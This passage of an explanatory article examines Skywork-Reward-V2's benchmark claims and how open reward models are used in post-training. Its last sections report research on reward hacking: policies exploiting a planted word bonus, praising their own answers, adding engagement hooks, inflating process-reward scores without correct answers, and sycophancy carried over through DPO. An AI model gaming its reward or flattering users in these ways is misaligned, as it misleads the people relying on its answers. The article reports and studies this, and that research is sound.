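The result weakens Skywork's most surprising claim about the 40M model, which is that it beat OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort by 79.9 to 67.5 on these knowledge questions. The claim is surprising because o3-mini reasons at length, while the 40M model is a classifier that makes a single pass. Without the instruction, the 40M model scores about the same as o3-mini originally did. Wang didn't retest o3-mini without the instruction, so we don't know how its score would have changed.

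But Wang's table also shows that most of the progress between Skywork's generations remained when the instruction was removed. The new Llama 3.1 8B model still beat the two first-generation models by more than 16 points, and the 40M model beat them by at least 13.

The finding is puzzling because Skywork had removed every training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a test prompt. The sentence about repeating the letter is 15 words long, so a working filter should have caught any prompt that copied it. Perhaps the filter missed some pairs, or the training data contained the same request in other words. Wang calls the test imperfect and doesn't claim that it proves contamination.

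He also found that Skywork had calculated its JudgeBench score unofficially, by averaging four subjects equally instead of counting every question equally. Skywork's method gives the 40M model 83.4% and o3-mini 86.2%. With the official method, Wang measured 82% for the 40M model, slightly above the 80.9% that the JudgeBench leaderboard gives o3-mini, so in this case Skywork's mistake had made its own model look worse than o3-mini.

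### Why one backbone did so much better

Wang was also suspicious that the Llama 3.1 8B model averaged 6.5 points more than the Qwen3 8B model, even though both were trained on the same 26 million pairs and Llama 3.1 came out about a year earlier. He suggested that an interaction between the older backbone and the preference data might have contaminated the results.

He overstated part of the gap. His figures of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench compare Qwen3 with the 40M model, which had more training data. With the same data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points.

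Llama has no general advantage, either. From 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, average scores rise steadily with size as the models alternate between the two families. Only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores above that trend. The team later trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the same data, and its score of 82.8 fell between those of the two 8-billion-parameter models.

At least some of this may simply come from the choice of base model. When Malik and colleagues compared the Tülu and older Skywork pairs, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also beat Qwen 2.5 7B by about six points on RewardBench 2, except when they combined the two datasets. Skywork-Reward-V2's gap on the same test is 5.9 points, though with a newer Qwen model.

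The curation process may also have favoured Llama. Skywork's preliminary reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B. If the reward models used to find mistakes and filter the pairs were also built on it, the data would address Llama's weaknesses better than Qwen's. Neither explanation accounts well for a ten-point gap on RM-Bench.

### What the later version added

Liu and colleagues revised the paper after July and added experiments that address several of Wang's points. The abstract now also claims strong results in downstream use, which the July abstract did not.

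The original contamination check, from July, looked only for 13-word matches with the first prompt of each test conversation. Lambert's search of Skywork's first dataset counted matching runs of seven words or more. The revised check looks for matching runs of 5 to 13 words in both prompts and answers, so it can catch copied answers that the July check would have missed. It still can't reliably catch a paraphrased question. Wang also warned that reordering multiple-choice options, or changing "A)" to "a.", can be enough to prevent a word match.

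The team also compared several models with human judgements on a private set of pairs that it had kept out of training:

| Model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% |
| V2 Qwen3 4B | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.1% |
| V2 Qwen3 1.7B | 71.0% |

Nobody could have copied this test from the internet, which answers one of Wang's worries. But Skywork built it in-house, so the people who judged the pairs may have followed the same guidelines as those who made the gold labels. That would give Skywork's models an advantage over GPT-4o and Claude.

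Policy training gives more convincing evidence that the scores can be trusted. On four chat tests, the Llama policy trained with the new Llama 3.1 8B reward model scored 40.9, compared with 34.4 for the one trained with the older 27B reward model. It also slightly beat Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 40.2. Skywork's policy led Meta's model on WildBench by 70.2 to 64.2 but trailed it on the older version of Arena Hard by 20.8 to 24.9. A Qwen 2.5 7B policy scored 52.3, compared with 51.2 for Alibaba's official chat model.

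These experiments used the models trained on 26 million pairs. They are good evidence that the recommended Llama model is useful for training, but they don't address the doubts that Wang's test raised about the 40M model in particular.

The revised paper lists Grok 4, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the models that labelled data in the final stage of annotation. The first three came out later in July 2025 and the other two in August, so none of them can have labelled the data behind the weights that Skywork published at the start of July. But the paper's scores for the Skywork-Reward-V2 models match those in the README, apart from a change of 0.2 points in one JudgeBench result and 0.1 points in one RM-Bench result. The list probably describes later work on the dataset, so readers can't assume that the annotation process in the revised paper is exactly the one that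 produced the published models.

Some scores for older models changed between the README and the revised paper. The README gives Skywork's first-generation 8B model, version 0.2, an RM-Bench score of 72.1 and an overall average of 70.2, while the revised paper gives 64.7 and 69.1. The lower RM-Bench score looks like an error, because the model does worse on easy comparisons than on normal ones, the reverse of every other model in the table. INF-ORM's average rose from 73.5 to 73.8. The paper also lists a small GRM model at 88.5 on RewardBench in one table and 80.5 in another. Such differences are too small to erase a lead of 12 to 15 points, but they are a reason not to trust small leads.

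### Is the data public, and has anyone else tested the models?

It is not clear whether Skywork has released SynPref-40M. The README and Skywork's announcement link to the models and the paper but not to a dataset. On Hugging Face, readers asked Liu and colleagues to publish the data, and the page shows no reply. A third-party summary of Liu and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper describes the dataset as publicly available, but that isn't enough to establish a release without a link from Skywork.

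The weights are public, however, and outsiders have tested them. Wang's runs on the original JudgeBench knowledge questions came within two points of Skywork's figures for all three V2 models he tried, so those scores are reproducible, whatever their cause. Huang and colleagues' 2026 test of long answers, in which a 3-billion-parameter V2 classifier came first, is more reassuring. The benchmark appeared after Skywork had published its weights, so the developers could not have tuned the model to it.

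Wang sees the leaderboards' incentives as the larger problem. He compares them to those in George Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, leaderboard readers can't tell an honest score from an inflated one when the training data is private. Developers who publish their data do extra work, invite scrutiny and may still rank lower, so some may give up.

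RewardBench's contamination flag unintentionally added to this incentive, because it could only mark models whose overlap people could find. Models trained on Skywork's first dataset were flagged, and the company then released its next generation of models without releasing their training data. That sequence fits Wang's argument, but it doesn't show why Skywork kept the data private.

Wang suggests labelling each leaderboard entry by how open it is and keeping some test questions private, as Scale AI does for its SEAL leaderboard. Private questions would stop developers from training on the test, though a developer who could submit many versions might still learn which ones score well. His most ambitious proposal is to train the same policy with each reward model and compare the results. That would be much harder to game, but he expects it to take a lot of resources.

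## What are open reward models used for now?

Many developers now use open reward models to label or filter the data a policy will learn from, or to grade finished answers. OpenAssistant's model card already listed both evaluation and RLHF as uses in 2023. Since then, DPO and verifiable rewards have replaced learned rewards in much of the training that once needed them. Wang's proposal to judge reward models by the policies they produce assumes that developers use them to train policies.

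### Why fewer training runs need one

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, says that practitioners often prefer methods like DPO to RLHF because online reinforcement learning needs careful tuning and a lot of compute. DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, so training doesn't require generating or scoring new responses.

DPO still needs a judgement of which answer in each pair is better, but it moved that decision into data preparation, where a person, a chat model or a reward model can make it. DPO learns only which answer is better, not by how much. It also sometimes makes both answers less likely, which shifts the policy towards text that nobody has judged.

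In 2025 verifiable rewards became the main reward signal for mathematics and code. The Allen Institute trained its OLMo 2 models, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), during this change. GPT-4o rated the answers for DPO, and automatic checks supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The team still trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but used them only as starting weights for PPO's value function, a network that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will receive. For its 1B and 32B models, the team switched to GRPO, which has no value function, so it no longer needed a reward model.

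No program can check an essay outline or a meal plan, and skill at mathematics doesn't seem to carry over to writing them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) used WildBench to test four reasoning models trained on mathematics. WildBench scores answers to real users' requests on a scale from −100 to 100. The best of the four, OpenThinker2-7B, scored 15.8, while Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 22.2. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored −10.2.

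### Labelling and filtering preference data

Skywork had used ArmoRM to label most of its first dataset. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, used another RLHFlow model, FsfairX, to check existing labels. They scored both answers in every pair of five public DPO datasets. On four of them, FsfairX agreed with the label only 70 to 80% of the time. Agreement was higher on the fifth, a dataset of code, where a missing feature or a syntax error makes the worse answer easier to spot.

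The team then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the best pairs in all five datasets. They selected pairs by both prompt quality and reward scores because neither worked well enough alone. UltraMix is 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks.

Djuhera and colleagues call FsfairX's scores an independent signal, but the model's training data included UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, two of the five datasets. This overlap makes the low agreement more striking, because FsfairX's scores contradicted many labels from sources it was trained on. It also biases the filter towards pairs that fit RLHFlow's 2024 mixture. A second reward model led to similar conclusions, which is somewhat reassuring.

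The Apertus team used Skywork-Reward-V2's Llama 3.1 8B reward model to prepare all of its uncontroversial preference data. For each prompt, the team collected ten answers from Apertus and others from other models, scored them with the reward model, and kept answers near the top and bottom of the score range. This applies best-of-N selection to training data, but keeps low-scoring answers too.

Raw Skywork scores have no fixed zero, so the team converted each one to a rank:

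$$q(x,y) = \frac{\text{number of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher than } y}{10}.$$

An answer that matches or beats eight of the ten gets 0.8, whether its raw score was 14 or −3. The training method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(q(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad Z = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1).$$

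The last term is DPO's implicit reward, where $Z$ had to cancel between two answers. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $Z$ has a simple formula and the policy can learn from one answer at a time. After an adjustment for length, β averaged about 0.03. This makes $\beta \log Z$ about 0.89, so training makes an answer more likely only if it matches or beats at least nine of the ten. QRPO and DPO did about equally well for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, and QRPO did better for the 70-billion.

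The team used the chat model Qwen3-32B instead of Skywork's model to rate answers on moral, political and cultural controversies, because public reward models don't reflect the values of a particular population. Qwen3-32B rated answers from 1 to 9 against a charter of 11 principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The principles are broad, though, so people who agree that an AI should prevent harm may still disagree on what it should say about a referendum.

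### Recent recipes with and without a reward model

The Allen Institute runs RewardBench, yet its *Olmo 3* (2025) used no reward model to label its preference pairs. For 125,000 pairs, the team labeled Qwen3-32B's answer as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected without judging either, assuming that the larger model's answer is better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. The team found that a large difference in quality within each pair was critical for DPO.

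The Swiss team also changed its method. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor trained with verifiable rewards and then with DPO on pairs scored by a language-model judge using written rubrics. By contrast, Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that ends with reinforcement learning against a Skywork-Reward-V2 model.

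| Recipe | Date | Source of preference judgements | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | January 2025 | GPT-4o | Only to start PPO's value function |
| Apertus | September 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2, and Qwen3-32B for controversial topics | Yes, to score training data |
| Olmo 3 | December 2025 | Size of the model that wrote the answer, and a GPT judge | Not for preference data |
| Rufus-Air | September 2026 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Yes, in the last stage |
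| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | Language-model judge | Not for preference data |

Five recipes can't establish a trend, but they do show that a separate reward model has become optional, even for teams that publish everything.

Rufus-Air also shows where such a model still helps. Amazon began with the training stages whose rewards are hardest to exploit and ended with the one that uses the reward model, to give the policy less time to exploit the reward model's errors. This last stage raised the score on Arena-Hard v2's difficult prompts from 83.1 to 89.1 and on creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0. In the team's own checks, scores on instruction-following and mathematics tests changed by at most 1.3 points. The creative writing score was still below the 60.3 of the official chat version of the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air.

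The 2025 reward model worked best with the oldest and simplest prompts, which came from Anthropic's 2022 conversations. The team used 75,815 of them after removing examples with empty or broken answers. With prompts from HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's varied 2025 dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. Prompts with complex constraints or agent tasks didn't work either, because the reward model's scores didn't reliably reflect whether an answer met the requirements.

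Chang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for long answers, but only when the raw score was positive. The scores have no fixed zero, so whether an answer's score is positive depends partly on arbitrary details of how Skywork trained its model.

Rewards for open-ended tasks can come from a rubric and a judge model instead of a trained reward model. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a rubric for each prompt before training began. They averaged the rubric score with an overall grade and, where possible, the results of small programs that check requirements such as length. With an open Qwen model as the judge, this method scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2 and 91.1 on RM-Bench, compared with 84.1 and 92.8 for Skywork-Reward-V2's Llama 3.1 8B model. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised a small Qwen policy's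 average on five tests from 51.4 to 60.1. The method's drawback is the compute it needs, because the judge answers a separate question for every criterion.

### Training a chat model to think first

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton combined the long reasoning of models like DeepSeek-R1 with the learned reward of RLHF. In their method, reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), the policy writes a plan and then an answer. The reward model scores only the answer, so training reinforces plans that tend to lead to high-scoring answers.

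The team first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 6,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash to teach them the format. It then ran GRPO on about 7,500 prompts real users had written to chatbots. The reward came from Skywork's first-generation 8B model, version 0.2, which the team chose for its strong results on reward benchmarks and in earlier training experiments. The team had run most of its own experiments before Skywork-Reward-V2 came out. For every policy that reasons, it trained a matching one the same way but without the reasoning.

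| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 |
| Trained without reasoning | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 | 83.6 |
| Trained with reasoning (RLMT) | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 56.5 | 32.1 | 77.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on three of the four tests. Reasoning clearly helped, but most of the gain on WildBench came without it. Fine-tuning on Gemini's answers alone brought the non-reasoning policy to 12.1, training against Skywork's scores added another 30 points, and reasoning added 8 more.

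Language models graded all four tests, so the team also ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts by hand, without knowing which model had written them. The answers came from policies trained from the base version of Llama. The reasoning policy won 62% of comparisons with its non-reasoning counterpart. With so few prompts, two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

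The reward model mattered more than the reasoning. The team repeated the experiment from the base version of Llama with two other reward models:

| Reward model | Chat average, no reasoning | Chat average, reasoning | MMLU-Redux, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 7.1 | 11.5 | 61.1 |
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 | 54.6 |
| Skywork 8B, version 0.2 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 61.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 33.1 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

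ArmoRM barely improved the policy in the Princeton experiment, even though people in the Berkeley experiment had preferred the policy trained on ArmoRM's choices to those trained on Skywork's. Berkeley trained with DPO on fixed pairs and had people vote on the results, while Princeton used online training and language-model judges. The best reward model may therefore depend on how developers use it.

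The last column shows that the score on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, fell by more than 13 points with Skywork-Reward-V2, although Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat. Precise instruction following also declined. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 75.6 to 57.1 after RLMT on IFEval, which checks rules such as avoiding commas. They attribute this to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether an answer obeys such a rule. Amazon encountered the same problem a year later.

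A training run can also combine learned and verifiable rewards. When half of the prompts were mathematics problems with checkable answers, the policy scored 24.0 on a mathematics test, almost as high as the 24.7 it scored when trained on mathematics alone. It scored 33.2 on WildBench, compared with 38.1 when trained on chat alone.

### Grading research reports and shopping advice

Companies now sell agents that search the web and write reports thousands of words long. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can grade these reports. Each of its 331 sets contains two to four reports on the same question, with lengths within 10% of each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini scored the reports against rubrics made for each question, and evaluators who had or were pursuing PhDs removed sets where they completely disagreed. The overall score below combines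 how well a reward model picks the best report in a set and how well it ranks all of them. Guessing would score about 36.

| Model | Pairs | Best of three | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 81.9 | 91.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 91.9 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
| Allen Institute 70B classifier | 66.3 | 69.6 | 63.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 66.7 | 61.6 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 58.8 | 63.0 | 55.3 |
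| FsfairX 8B | 63.8 | 49.3 | 49.7 |

The classifiers do much worse here than on Huang and colleagues' test of long answers, so length can't be the whole problem. A good research report has to cover the points that matter for its question, and the classifiers weren't trained to identify those points. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have had some advantage because a larger Gemini model helped make the labels.

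The judges read all the reports in a set together, while the classifiers scored each one separately. When judges scored reports one at a time, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 24.8 points. Qwen3-235B dropped from 81.3% to 52.5%, well below Skywork's small classifier. Accuracy fell because judges gave most reports an 80 or an 85, which produced many ties. The classifier may still be the better tool for a developer who needs a separate score for each report.

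In 52 cases where at least two judges chose wrongly, 63.5% of the errors came from judges using criteria that weren't in the rubric. The judges hadn't seen the rubric, so some of the choices counted as errors are reasonable disagreements about what a report should cover.

Shopping is another task without a checkable answer. In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a generative reward model for the shopping agent on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao. They worked back from each purchase through the shopper's searches and comparisons, and turned these into conversations with two candidate replies, one of which fits what the shopper went on to do. The reward model writes a weighted list of criteria and scores both replies on each. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing the right reply, with partial credit for factual claims that the product data supported.

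On 373 decisions labelled by e-commerce experts, where a judge gets credit only if it makes the same choice in both orders, the results were:

| Reward model or judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| E-GenRM 27B, with product lookup | 87.4 |
| E-GenRM 27B | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with a rubric | 80.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a rubric | 75.1 |
| 27B classifier trained on the shopping pairs | 66.2 |
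| RM-R1 32B, distilled from R1 | 48.0 |

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which had no training on shopping, beat a classifier more than three times its size that had trained on Alibaba's own pairs. Alibaba used fewer than 7,000 training examples and Skywork used 26 million pairs, so general preference data seems to help a lot, even for shopping. The scoring rule also favours classifiers that score replies separately, as it does on JudgeBench.

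Sun and colleagues then trained a shopping agent with GRPO, using E-GenRM's judgements as the reward. The agent's offline score rose from 0.653 to 0.728, compared with 0.715 when an expert-calibrated Gemini judge supplied the reward. In a 14-day test on Taobao, the share of effective assistance rose by 1.39 percentage points and user satisfaction by 2.33. Few reward models have such evidence from real customers. But purchases are an imperfect signal, because people don't always buy what suits them best.

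### How one model's preferences reach many others

GPT-4's ratings helped train ArmoRM, ArmoRM's labels helped train a Skywork model, and that model provided the rewards for training the Princeton policies. A preference in GPT-4's 2023 ratings could therefore carry over to the policies without anyone choosing it.

Researchers also use these models as the ground truth for judging other reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of imperfect rewards, used ArmoRM's preferences this way in some experiments. Both of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models it tested agreed with ArmoRM on 72.0% of pairs, and the smallest agreed on 64.7%. Two good open reward models can therefore disagree on more than a quarter of pairs, so a policy's behaviour will depend on which one its developer uses to train it.

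Some of these preferences come from the backbone. For example, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that Llama-based reward models lean towards agency, while Gemma-based ones lean towards communion.

To test whether preference data removes this difference, the team trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on Skywork's 77,000 cleaned pairs with identical settings. The gap narrowed only during the first third of training. With a different dataset, the two came close together after roughly 100,000 pairs, but a Qwen-based model still differed from both. Llama and Gemma versions of GRM, the design that keeps the language model's original output layer, remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs. The team suspects that keeping this layer preserves the backbone's values.

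Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from hundreds of times as many pairs, so its backbones may matter less. The study's ten public models predate it, and the study tested only one-word answers. Still, a developer who picks the Qwen version over the Llama version for its licence or speed may also be choosing slightly different values.

Dropping the reward model doesn't stop biases from spreading. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the unjudged pairs, which each contain an answer from a large Qwen model and one from a tiny one, led to more of this behaviour than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. A judge might mark down a flattering answer, but always preferring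 the larger model's answer passes on both that model's good and bad tendencies.

### How policies exploit a reward model's errors

A policy over-optimises a reward model when it exploits the model's errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how researchers measure this as the gap between scores from the reward model used in training and scores from another held back for comparison. Amazon monitored its policy on held-out prompts, but scored it with the same Skywork model that supplied the training reward. This can detect overfitting to the training prompts, but not over-optimisation of the reward model.

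Bhaskar and colleagues planted an error to see how fast policies would find it. They added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, to the Skywork score of any answer containing the word "absolutely". The table shows the percentage of answers that used the word:

| Training step | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

Both policies learned the trick almost completely, and the reasoning policy learned it sooner. With the normal reward, both also wrote answers about 170 words longer than before. The non-reasoning policy added more bullet points. The reasoning policy more often praised its own answer, such as by calling it comprehensive, and more often ended with an offer meant to keep the user talking. These habits are harder to remove with a simple penalty than extra length is.

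The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where the true answers are known. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies against two open process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

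The policy had partly learned a style that Skywork's model scores highly. In one test, the average reward was 0.246 for the starting policy's solutions and 0.641 for the trained policy's. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average reward to 0.472, so more than 40% of the gain had come from phrasing alone. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, even though almost none of the answers were right.
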